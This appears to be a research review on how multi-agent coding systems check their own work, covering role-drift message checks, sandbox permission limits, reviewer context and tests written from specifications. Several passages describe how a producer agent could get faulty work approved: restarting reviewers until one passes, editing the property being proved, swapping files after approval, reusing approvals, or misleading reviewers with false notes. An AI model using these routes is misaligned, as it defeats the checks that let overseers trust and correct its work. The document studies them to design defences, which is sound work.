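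There is evidence that agents violate their roles, but it is difficult to say how often they do so in ordinary use. A 2025 analysis of more than 1,600 execution traces from seven multi-agent frameworks found that misalignment between agents and failures of verification were among the main categories of failure. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, includes both disobeying a role specification and missing or incomplete verification as failure modes. It is weaker evidence of how common each mode is, because the percentages differ between revisions of the taxonomy. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks on the messages agents hand over, leaves the percentages out for that reason.

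### Checks on each message

A message check examines an agent's message before other agents receive it. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) presents one such check, called Agent Trajectory Control, which is meant to prevent role drift, defined as a turn in which an agent breaches its role's contract. In one example, an agent whose job is to execute tasks announces that it will mark a request as approved in shared memory. In the corrected message, the agent says that it can respond only after the memory agent has updated the record and the verifier has confirmed the approval.

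The method starts by converting the message, along with its context, into a vector z, a list of numbers that represents what the message does. Each role has its own region of the same space, built from a description of the role and examples of messages that fit it. Four scores then measure how far the message departs from the role:

- **Out-of-role deviation:** D_out = ‖(I − P)z‖², where P projects z onto the agent's own role region. This is the squared length of the part of the message that lies outside the role.
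- **Leakage:** D_leak = ‖Qz‖², where Q projects z onto the space spanned by all the other roles. It measures how much the message resembles their work.
- **Linguistic violation:** D_ling adds up a classifier's confidence that the message contains kinds of speech the role does not allow, such as delegating or executing.
- **Logical violation:** D_logic counts the prohibited behaviours that are present and the required behaviours that are missing.

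The combined score, or role-drift energy, is a weighted sum:

E = αD_out + βD_leak + γD_ling + δD_logic

Maliha and colleagues set the weights to α = 1, β = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75. In a pilot sample, drifted turns had average scores of 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31. Their energy was therefore 0.57 + 0.49 + 0.18 + 0.23, or about 1.47, compared with 0.36 for turns that stayed in role.

The correction step looks for a vector z′ inside the agent's role region that minimises

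‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖²

The first term keeps the target close to the original message, and the second pushes it away from other roles. Suppose a verifier's region is a single axis for checking, the only other role is planning, and the two axes are at right angles. A message with 0.6 of checking and 0.8 of planning is at (0.6, 0.8), and its target is (0.6, 0), which removes the planning. The second term makes no difference here, because nothing on the checking axis counts as planning. It matters when roles overlap, as they usually do. For example, planners and verifiers both reason about evidence.

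A language model then rewrites the message to match the target, and the system scores the new version before releasing it. The mathematical guarantee covers only the target vector, so the rewritten text may still violate the role. In the published algorithm, the system records this second score but does not use it to block the message.

Maliha and colleagues tested the method on teams of ten agents that all used the same model. EntCollabBench consists of business workflows with permissions and approvals, and SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked version of SWE-bench. Role consistency is the share of turns that fit the agent's role.

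| Method | Role consistency, EntCollabBench | Workflows completed | Role consistency, SWE-bench Verified | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 72.6% | 61.3% | 68.7% | 31.8% |
| Fixed workflow | 82.6% | 68.1% | 78.6% | 36.9% |
| Agent Trajectory Control | 91.8% | 74.6% | 88.7% | 42.3% |

On the business workflows, agents given only prompts left their roles in about 27 of every 100 turns. A fixed order of communication reduced this to about 17, and message checks reduced it to about 8. In a harder test with twelve agents from several model families, message checks used about 5% more tokens and took about 14% longer than the fixed workflow.

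The consistency figures come from a model that judges messages against a fixed rubric. This favours the method somewhat, because the method rewrites messages to resemble a role description and the judge then decides whether they fit the role. The task results are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the judge. But they do not show whether the verifiers caught more faults, and a verifier can approve faulty code without leaving its role.

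Other model-based checks have performed poorly when the limits were vague. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined the automatic approval modes of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, in which a permission checker approves actions in place of the user. Given only the user's original request, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions outside its scope. They did better when the scope was stated explicitly. Message checks are therefore most useful for limits that depend on meaning, such as a ban on planning, and are a poor substitute for removing write access.

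### Limits set by tools and the operating system

System limits restrict which files an agent can change and which programs it can start, regardless of what it has read or written. They are the natural way to enforce permissions to edit, run and release. The main difficulty is that an agent that loses one tool may still be able to reach the same result another way.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three coding agents with 13 configurations. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and determined which participants could bring about each one. OpenCode, one of the agents, has a planning mode that removes the ordinary file-editing tool but leaves the command line available. Its planning and building modes could achieve the same 537 outcomes, and one participant was enough for each. Gemini CLI's planning mode also removes the command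 line and could achieve only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the program's other modes.

A reviewer without an editing tool may still be able to change the code through the command line. Removing the command line could prevent the reviewer from running tests. A better arrangement is to give the reviewer a read-only copy of the code and a separate directory for test results.

L3M, a system from Amazon, applies such limits throughout (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). Each agent holds a grant, a record of what it may do. When the agent starts, the system creates tokens for the permissions in its grant, such as access to one directory or one website. Every operation on files, programs or the network requires the matching token, and the system offers the agent only tools that its tokens cover. A persuasive message can change what the agent asks for, but it cannot change which tokens the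 agent has.

One arrangement that L3M supports is a builder that cannot run what it built. The work has three stages:

1. The builder downloads the program's dependencies, with network access but no access to the private source code.
2. It compiles the source code, this time without network access.
3. A separate agent, the runner, runs the finished program. The runner cannot change the program or its source and can write only to a new output directory.

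The runner identifies the program by its hash, a short value calculated from its exact bytes. If someone inserts a malicious instruction into the builder's context, the resulting program doesn't run until another party passes it to the runner. The separation is incomplete because compiling can execute code, so the build stage needs its own sandbox.

This arrangement is stricter than the permission table above, which lets the producer run its code, for example to debug a payment service. To prevent self-validation, it is enough to exclude the producer's own runs as evidence and do the deciding run on a copy the producer cannot change.

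L3M also ties each approval to the exact contents of the approved files. When a person approves a build file and the scripts it calls, the system stores a hash of what that person read, and any later edit withdraws the approval. Jing arrived at the same rule after an early version of a similar system checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file. Jing also found that approvals had to be single-use to keep agents from reusing them.

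The third safeguard is that no agent can grant rights to itself. A person issues the first grant, and an agent can give the agents it starts only rights within its own grant. The system refuses any request for more. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved this property for the code that handles grants. They proved properties of individual checks, but they only argue that the whole system is safe. The proofs don't establish that a patch is correct.

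These limits can make agents less capable. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of 37 Terminal-Bench tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. L3M had a success rate of 41.7% with a command line and no review. The rate fell to 27.0% when they removed the command line and allowed only actions that the system could undo or had bounded in advance. Claude Code reached 59.5% with its permission checks turned off, although part of that difference may be because L3M was an early version that its developers had not tuned.

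Reviewing commands was less damaging than removing them. In a separate comparison, a second model without tools reviewed each command before it ran. The success rate hardly changed, but the agents made about 85% more model calls and used about 50% more tokens. The reviewer and the agent eventually agreed that about 90% of the commands were safe.

None of these runs measured whether the restrictions stopped a faulty or malicious change. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes more generally that researchers have not tested how well separation designs work in software repositories. It recommends deriving permissions from each task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test does not gain write access to the release pipeline.

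### When the producer controls its reviewer

A team can follow the permission table and still end up with self-approval. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Even if the reviewer is a separate agent and only it can record a verdict, a producer that starts, configures or replaces the reviewer can determine that verdict.

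A producer that starts the review of its own work chooses when the review happens and which version of the code it covers. It can request a review before adding a difficult feature, or leave a changed payment module out of the list of files. These omissions can be unintentional, because an agent that overlooked retries while writing the code is also likely to overlook them when it describes what needs review.

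A producer that controls configuration can change the standard for its own work. Eisenach and colleagues point out that an agent improving L3M could not build a version that breaks a proved property, but it could edit the statement of the property and then build. They therefore recommend that someone else control the specification and the evaluation criteria. A setting can also remove the reviewer. In the AuthorityLens study, 279 outcomes in Codex required a second participant in the modes with approval, and none did in full-access mode.

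A producer that can replace its reviewer is more likely to get faulty work approved. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a particular faulty program 20% of the time. If the producer can discard each rejection and start another reviewer, its chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming the verdicts are independent. The chance is lower if the reviewers tend to agree. An instruction to repeat the review until it passes has the same effect as deliberately searching for a lenient reviewer.

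Under L3M's rule on grants, an agent can pass on only the rights it has. If the right to record a verdict is part of a grant, a producer without that right cannot create a reviewer that has it. But an orchestrating agent that starts the reviewer would also need the right, and could then approve the work itself. A person can avoid this by issuing the reviewer's grant directly.

The trigger for a review can also be outside the producer's control. In L3M, a parent agent can attach a condition that another agent cannot remove, such as waking that agent whenever the main branch changes. A reviewer that wakes for every new version does not need the producer to request a review. To prevent repeated attempts, the system can record each rejection and refuse to review the same bytes again. A producer could get around that by changing a comment, so the number of rounds also needs a limit. Sion and April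 set such a limit and, when it is reached, report any guarantee that the program still violates.

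## What a reviewer is allowed to see

Even when only the reviewer can record a verdict, it can still base that verdict on the producer's account of the work. An orchestrator can leave that account out of the reviewer's context, but material that misleads a reviewer often also contains information the reviewer needs.

### What an orchestrator can withhold

The table lists six kinds of material, the bias that removing each one should reduce, and what the reviewer loses.

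| Withheld material | Bias that removal should reduce | Useful information lost |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's conversation | Leniency towards the model's own turns, and attachment to early decisions | Requirements the user added along the way, and approaches that already failed |
| The producer's reasoning | Being persuaded by a plausible argument | Why an odd-looking line is there |
| The producer's summary | Accepting claims of completeness, and looking only where the summary points | A guide to what changed, and any gaps the producer admits |
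| Earlier verdicts | Deference to a previous reviewer | Real faults that someone has already found |
| The author's identity | Trust or suspicion based on reputation | A reason to inspect some work more closely |
| The original request | Reading the intended behaviour into work that lacks it | The standard for judging the work, including what is missing from it |

The original request normally comes from the user, while the rest of the material comes from the producer. Without the request's line about retries, a reviewer would have to guess that the payment service must never charge twice.

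A new session leaves out the earlier conversation, but an orchestrator may still copy the producer's reasoning into the new session. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that visible reasoning misled models judging whether an answer was correct. The pattern was similar whether the judge was a separate model or had just produced the answer itself, so a new session gives little protection if it includes the producer's reasoning.

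### Cross-Context Review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports the most direct test of a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted 150 errors, giving each artefact one wrong fact, one internal contradiction, one problem that would appear in real use, one passage that readers could misunderstand and one omission.

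The same model reviewed each artefact under four conditions, three times per condition, for a total of 360 reviews. Song compared the conditions using F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One artefact was a Korean business-day calculator. Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and the planted error made the code treat a day as a weekend only if its number was 6 or more, so Saturdays counted as business days.

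Suppose a reviewer reports four problems in the calculator, including this one. A program checks which of them match planted errors, using rules from the appendix of *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). A finding gets three points for naming the right line, up to four for sharing keywords with the description of the error, and one for the right error type. A match requires two points, so naming the line with the weekend test is enough. If one other finding also matches, precision is 2/4, or 50%, and recall is 2/5, or 40%. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. The other two findings count as false positives, even if one of them is a real bug that nobody planted.

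The results below come from the revised version of *Cross-Context Review*. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the last column differs slightly from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artefact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One same-session review | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
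| Fresh session with the request | Request and artefact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second same-session review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session led a single same-session review by 1.5 points. It raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer of the planted errors.

### How the revision narrowed the result

The first version reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives in every run, but Song had tested only the first run. Song later re-examined the records and found that the fresh session ranked first only in that run.

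| F1 by run | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| One same-session review | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded (19.4%) |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second same-session review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. There was no way to confirm that these findings were unedited model output. The run's low score had pulled the same-session average down to 24.5%, which made the fresh session look better.

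Song then averaged each artefact's scores across the remaining runs and corrected for the three comparisons. Only the lead over repeated same-session review was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The p-value was 0.057 against the fresh session with the request and 0.26 against a single same-session review. With the excluded run restored, both would have been 0.043, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

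The surviving comparison has problems too. According to Song's later paper, the script included an instruction for the second same-session reviewer to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. The second review reported about as many problems as a single review (5.5 against 5.6), which suggests that the score covers only the second pass. If so, the instruction alone could have lowered recall by steering the model away from errors it had already found. Also, in the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean. The matching program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

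These results don't support the common claim that a new session fixes self-review. Even if the fresh reviewer's 1.5-point lead is real, it still missed almost three-quarters of the planted errors. The results don't rule out a benefit either, because the fresh session's score varied from 23.7% to 37.2% between runs, which could easily hide a real advantage of a few points. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of teaching slides, lists a version of this claim among common misunderstandings: that a fresh context improves quality even when the new agent repeats the same role.

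Song's own paper is a small example. Fresh sessions found 15 errors in the draft, and a later session found ten more in the references, including invented author names. The first published version still contained the incorrect statement about the ranking.

### Why the self-attribution result is stronger

Khullar and colleagues found a much clearer benefit from a new context when models rated their own patches. Both results can be correct because the two experiments used different tasks.

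Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, whereas Song asked for a list of errors. A model may rate a bad patch too generously and still list its faults when a prompt tells it to check for five kinds of problem. Song's same-session reviewers reported more problems than the fresh ones, 5.6 per artefact against 4.5, whereas lenient reviewers would report fewer. The measures differ in the same way. A high AUROC requires only well-ordered ratings, while a high F1 requires the reviewer to find and describe the errors.

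Where the errors came from may also matter. Self-attribution bias was strongest when a model rated its own patches, but in Song's study, separate sessions introduced the errors by altering finished artefacts. The same-session reviewer had not introduced these errors in that conversation, which may have weakened any tendency to defend them.

The reviewers also had different information. In the rating experiment, the new context included the issue the patch was meant to resolve. Song's fresh reviewer saw neither the conversation nor the request, so a benefit from removing the conversation could have hidden harm from removing the request. However, the fresh session that kept the request scored no better.

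A new session is therefore most justified when the reviewer is giving a score or an approval. It is also an easy precaution when the reviewer is looking for faults, but it is unlikely to help much by itself.

### Repeated review rounds

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviewing again helps when one review misses most of the errors, using the same 30 artefacts. In the main version, a fresh reviewer examined the artefact and wrote follow-up questions. Another session, which saw only the artefact and the questions, answered as the author. A second reviewer then received the artefact with the questions and answers.

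| Measure | One review | Two rounds with questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found per artefact | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| False positives per artefact | 5.23 | 8.47 |
| Recall | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| F1 | 37.6% | 30.3% |

False positives rose by 62%. Recall also rose, although Song's later paper says it did not. The scores are higher than in *Cross-Context Review* because Song changed the matching program, so the two sets are not comparable.

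In one code artefact, the first round found three planted errors. The second produced seven new findings, but only one was genuine. The rest included style suggestions and speculation about performance. Song attributes this to pressure to report something new after the easier errors are gone. In a pilot, some second-round reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the artefact. Telling them not to do this reduced false positives only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artefact.

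Song concludes that the best number of rounds is one. That follows if F1 is the right measure, but F1 doesn't measure how much harm a missed error does. The second round produced about eight extra false positives for each extra planted error it found. Checking eight false alarms may be worthwhile to catch a double charge in a payment service, but not to find a misleading sentence in a tutorial. Some increase in false positives was inevitable because the two-round score pools findings from both reviews.

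Running reviews in parallel may be a better use of the same effort. When Song combined three independent reviews and kept only the findings that at least two shared, F1 was 39.3%. This was well above the two-round result but only slightly above a single review, even though it required three times as many reviews.

A further risk of real exchanges with the producer is that it may talk the reviewer out of a rejection without supplying any evidence. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tested how models that approve or deny requests respond to unverified claims. In seven settings, a claim sent as a reply to a denial won approval 14 to 49 percentage points more often than the same claim in a fresh request. GPT-6.1-Sol was the exception. The replies and the fresh requests also labelled the claim differently, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

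### Telling a reviewer that work has already passed

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether a reviewer becomes more lenient when it learns that someone has already checked the work. Most models do, though by widely varying amounts, and a few become stricter.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different statements attached. The C and C++ set contained 435 vulnerable functions and 435 safe counterparts. When the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE", Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for vulnerabilities was 12 percentage points lower than with a neutral prompt. A milder statement, that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks, lowered the rate by 2.3 points. GPT 5.2's detection rate barely changed with the reassurance, but it fell by 9 points when the prompt said that the code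 was vulnerable.

Across the models, false alarms rose and fell almost exactly in step with detection. The statements changed how readily a model flagged code but didn't make it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Warning a reviewer that the work is probably faulty therefore doesn't correct leniency, since it mostly produces more complaints, both valid and false.

In the same study, vulnerability detection by the five open models averaged 18 points lower when the prompt credited the code to a principal security engineer than when it credited a newly hired junior developer. The difference was under 5 points for the three commercial models. Hiding the author therefore helps more with some models than others, and it removes little that a reviewer needs, because the code is the same whoever wrote it.

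Specific assurances can be as harmful as general ones. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) attached notes about particular operations to C and C++ functions and asked models to look for vulnerabilities. Notes falsely stating that a missing safety check was present lowered detection by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes falsely stating that an existing check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

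A false note can sway judges even when they have tools to check the work themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. Depending on the judge and the dataset, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. In 67% to 75% of their reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

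In four of the five datasets, a note saying that the work had failed did more harm than one saying that it had passed. But in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, false approval did more harm, which fits Liu and Gao's finding that reassurance is the greater danger in code. A vague claim that some requirement is unmet may also be harder to disprove than a claim that a particular check is missing.

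A small pilot in *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) shows how this could undermine a chain of reviewers. One session listed 15 problems across three artefacts. A second session, shown the list and the reasoning behind it, confirmed all 15, and a third then accepted them all. The later sessions removed none of the false positives, so the F1 score stayed at 32.9% throughout. The pilot didn't include a second session without the first one's reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from a general tendency to agree.

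Withholding an earlier verdict deprives the reviewer of useful information when the verdict is right. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced harmful reversals but also discarded helpful corrections. As a compromise, an earlier finding can be passed on as something to check. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, asking a judge to look for a category of error swayed it far less than asserting that the error was there. Liu and Gao used a separate model call to check each note against the code, then showed the auditor which notes were false. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, while a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

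### Handing over the specification and the work

One practical arrangement gives the reviewer the specification and the artefact, but not the producer's account of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting a separate reviewer with the acceptance criteria and the work, and telling it to test each claim. UT Austin's slides similarly advise giving the reviewer the code changes without the builder's account of them.

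One reason to withhold the agent's account from a reviewer is that summaries lose qualifications. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes cases where an agent reports that an action is authorised but that nobody has verified this. Ordinary summarising software can keep the claim and drop the warning, and a model deciding whether to allow the action then approves it more often. Telling models to distrust unverified claims worked for some, but others rejected too much or remained vulnerable.

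The producer's logs can mislead a reviewer, just as its prose can. In an example from *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an agent had to rank documents by similarity and return the fifth, but it got the ranking wrong. The verifier compared the answer with the agent's recorded run, found that they agreed, and gave the answer a score of 0.9998. A reviewer should therefore run the work again instead of accepting recorded results.

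The evidence for showing a reviewer the specification comes mainly from work on text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what a judge saw alongside an answer. Access to the source material raised the share of errors found by 32 percentage points, and stating the requirements removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer. Showing the user's question improved neither measure.

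That distinction may help explain why the request did not help in *Cross-Context Review*. Song supplied the prompt that produced the artefact, which is closer to a question than to a list of requirements. None of the five checks in the review prompt covered whether the artefact did what the user wanted, and a reader could spot many of the planted errors, such as contradictions, without knowing the request. The lower score is a reason to be cautious about adding material to the reviewer's context, but it is little evidence about checking software against a specification.

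A reviewer without the requirements can make good work worse. Kumar and colleagues also had a system revise its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge could not see the task, the share of constraints that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. In an exploratory test, feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the share nearly as much. A reviewer of the payment service who lacked the requirements could mistake the protection against duplicate charges for needless code and ask the producer to remove it.

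Evidence from agents points the same way but is less conclusive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes verifiers that approved work without checking whether it addressed the user's task. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) found faults that reviewers rarely flagged when they saw a research agent's output without the requirements. The comparison checker had more information and a different task, so the experiment doesn't establish that the missing requirements caused the misses. The most direct test of the arrangement would be to give code reviewers the same specification and code with and without the producer's summary, but none of these studies did so.

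A narrower alternative is to give the reviewer one claim at a time. In *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's description of its own agent system, the verifier receives a specific claim, the supporting evidence and the relevant constraint, and looks for counterexamples. The developer argues that a verifier asked to solve the whole problem again would add its own errors. Checking individual claims saves effort, but whoever selects them also decides what goes unchecked. For example, if the producer never claims that retries are safe, nobody may test them.

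Shortening the specification involves a similar choice. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source could still find 98% of the errors it could find with all of it, and that placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. An orchestrator could therefore send only the relevant sections, but it might leave out the line about retries for the same reason that the producer overlooked it. If the whole specification fits in the reviewer's context, sending all of it is usually safer, despite the small loss from extra text. Any requirement that the user added during the producer's conversation must also go into the specification before the review begins.

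## Tests written without sight of the code

A reviewer with a fresh context, the full specification and none of the producer's commentary can still take its idea of correct behaviour from the code. The danger is greatest when the reviewer writes tests, because every test needs an expected result and the reviewer can copy it from what the code does. The reviewer can avoid this by writing its tests from the specification before it sees the code.

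### How faulty code misleads a test writer

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described an early system in which one agent wrote a program from a task description and another wrote tests from the same description without seeing the program. An ordinary script ran the tests and returned any error messages to the programming agent. With GPT-3.5, a known correct solution passed 87.8% of these tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. When a single agent wrote the program and then the tests in one conversation, the figure was 61.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the code, because the single agent also had two jobs.

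Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested that effect directly in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short Python tasks, and kept only the programs that gave wrong answers. They dropped those that failed more than half of the existing tests, since almost any test would expose them, and chose the remaining fault that was hardest to detect for each task. The models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

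Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the conversation that had produced the faulty code. Adding the faulty code to the description in a new session lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, about as much as continuing the original conversation did (8 to 18 points). Once a model could see the code, the description added only about 2 points, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the code.

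Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from the description alone often triggered faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code in view, yet detected more faults. Many of the tests written with the code in view must therefore have run the faulty behaviour and accepted the result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a model treats a bug as intended and writes a test that requires it.

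Asking the models to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, did not close the gap. On one benchmark, even tests written from deliberately weakened descriptions, without the code, detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code together. But even the best condition missed about three-quarters of the faults, so tests written without the code can still miss subtle ones.

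### The two-phase procedure

Sion and April withhold the code at first and supply it later. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The verifier receives the specification and the program's public interface, meaning the functions or requests it can call and the inputs they take.
2. It writes tests from these. Some check single examples, some check rules that should hold for any input, and some run sequences of operations. For a payment service, the sequences would include forbidden ones, such as refunding a payment that the service never collected.
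3. The orchestrator freezes the tests, so the verifier can no longer change them.
4. The verifier receives read-only access to the code. It can now add tests aimed at particular parts of the program, such as its error handling.
5. It checks how strong its tests are by running them on altered copies of the program, and adds tests where they prove too weak.
6. For each failure, the producer receives a counterexample, but neither the test nor a fix. The producer revises the program or disputes the counterexample, and the orchestrator runs the frozen tests again.

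The fifth step is mutation analysis. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a different comparison or a missing check. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails on it. If all the tests pass, it survives, which usually means the tests don't cover the changed behaviour.

Suppose the payment service allows a refund if at most 30 days have passed since delivery. A mutant changes "at most" to "less than". Tests on days 10 and 45 give the same results for both versions, so the mutant survives. The verifier can kill it by adding a test on day 30, when the original allows the refund and the mutant refuses it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. The mutation score is the share of the other mutants that the tests kill.

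Mutation analysis measures whether tests fail when the program is changed, but not whether the program is correct. If the code wrongly counts from the order date, a verifier could kill every mutant with tests that also count from the order date. The tests from the first phase guard against this because the verifier wrote them before seeing the code, so it could not copy the mistake.

### Sion and April's experiment

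Sion and April registered two hypotheses before the main experiment. They predicted that a verifier using both phases would detect more faults than the producer's own tests, and that a verifier from another provider would perform differently from one using the producer's model.

They used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the documents and payments service themselves, while Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote the room-booking service and Qwen 3.7-Plus the equipment-loans service. The services had 46 seeded faults in total. Each fault was a small edit that made a correct reference program fail a hidden test suite while still passing the visible tests.

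In each run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the specification and visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and revised both for up to five rounds. Verifiers in fresh contexts then wrote further tests under four conditions. The researchers ran each service five times and counted the seeded faults each set of tests detected. They ignored any test that failed on the reference program, so a verifier could not gain by rejecting correct behaviour.

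| Source of the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Verifier, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Verifier, with the code from the start | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Verifier, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Verifier from another provider, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

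The statistical test compared the two-phase verifier with the producer fault by fault. The verifier detected 11 faults more often, the producer detected 1 fault more often, and they tied on the other 34. If neither had an advantage, each of the 12 untied faults would be equally likely to favour either side, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 26 in 4,096, or about 0.006. This is strong evidence of a real difference for these services, though it rests on only 12 faults.

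The clearest example is the key for recognising repeated requests. The specification ties the key to a user, but the producer never tested it across sessions. Suppose a customer's connection drops just after the service stores a payment. The app signs in again, which starts a new session, and resends the request with the same key. A correct service finds the key under the customer's account and returns the record of the original payment. With the seeded fault, the service looks for the key under the new session, finds nothing and charges the customer again.

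A test that sends both requests within one session passes whether or not the fault is present. To detect the fault, a test must sign the same user in twice, use the same key each time and check that only one payment exists. A second seeded fault similarly tied the markers that track a user's place in a long list to the session instead of the user. Across five runs, the producer's tests detected these two faults in 0 of 10 cases, and the two-phase verifier detected them in 6 of 10.

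The verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, did no better than the producer's own tests. Compared with the two-phase verifier that used the producer's model, it detected 13 faults less often and none more often (p = 0.0005). The experiment compared only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that using a different model is a disadvantage in general. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task or put less computation into it. It used about 70,000 tokens per run, against 126,000 for the Claude verifier.

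### Whether the order of the phases matters

In Sion and April's experiment, the verifier that had the code from the start detected more faults on average than the one that never saw it (93.7% against 90.6%). Konstantinou and colleagues found the reverse, probably because they used faulty programs. Sion and April's producer wrote only correct programs, so reading the code could not mislead the verifier and could only reveal details worth testing.

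Writing the first tests from the specification is therefore a precaution against faulty code. It did not reduce detection when the code was correct, since the two-phase verifier had the highest average. Neither study ran the whole procedure on faulty programs, so how much it helps when the code is wrong is untested.

The specification-first phase also helped expose unclear points in the specification, with the verifier reporting at least one in 91% of these runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents and payments service, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The two-phase Claude verifier raised that question in all five runs. Neither the producer nor the verifier that began with the code ever raised it, perhaps because a working program already implements an answer to such questions.

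The main result has further limits. Seeded faults are small edits to a correct program, and agents' mistakes may be larger or harder to isolate. On the equipment-loans service, the producer and all three Claude verifiers detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. The largest gain came from the service the researchers had written themselves, and they had revised its specification after a pilot to include subtle interactions. The advantage held on the two services they had not written (seven faults to none, p = 0.016), but all seven faults came from room booking.

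### False oracles and blocked releases

A verifier that works only from the specification can misread it too, and write tests that expect the wrong result (false oracles). Sion and April counted these by running each test on the reference program. They also tried a release rule that blocked any program that failed a visible test or one of the verifier's tests. All 15 final programs were correct, so every block was a mistake.

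| Verifier | Extra tokens per run | False oracles | Correct programs blocked at first | Blocked after fixing the test software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 67,400 | 1.9% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Code from the start | 76,400 | 1.0% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Both phases | 125,900 | 0.7% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Another provider, both phases | 69,800 | 2.3% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Most of the initial blocks came from a defect in the researchers' own software. Some tests take inputs so that one test can cover several cases, but the software ran every test without inputs. The tests that needed them failed on every program, including the reference, and made up 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid. When the researchers ran these tests properly, the two-phase verifier's lead over the producer became 11 faults to none.

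Even with the software fixed, the rule blocked 8 of 15 correct programs when it relied on the two-phase verifier's tests, although fewer than 1% of those tests were false. This can happen because a single false test can block a release. If each of a suite's 100 tests has an independent 0.7% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false test is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. A larger suite may detect more faults, but it is also more likely to block a correct program.

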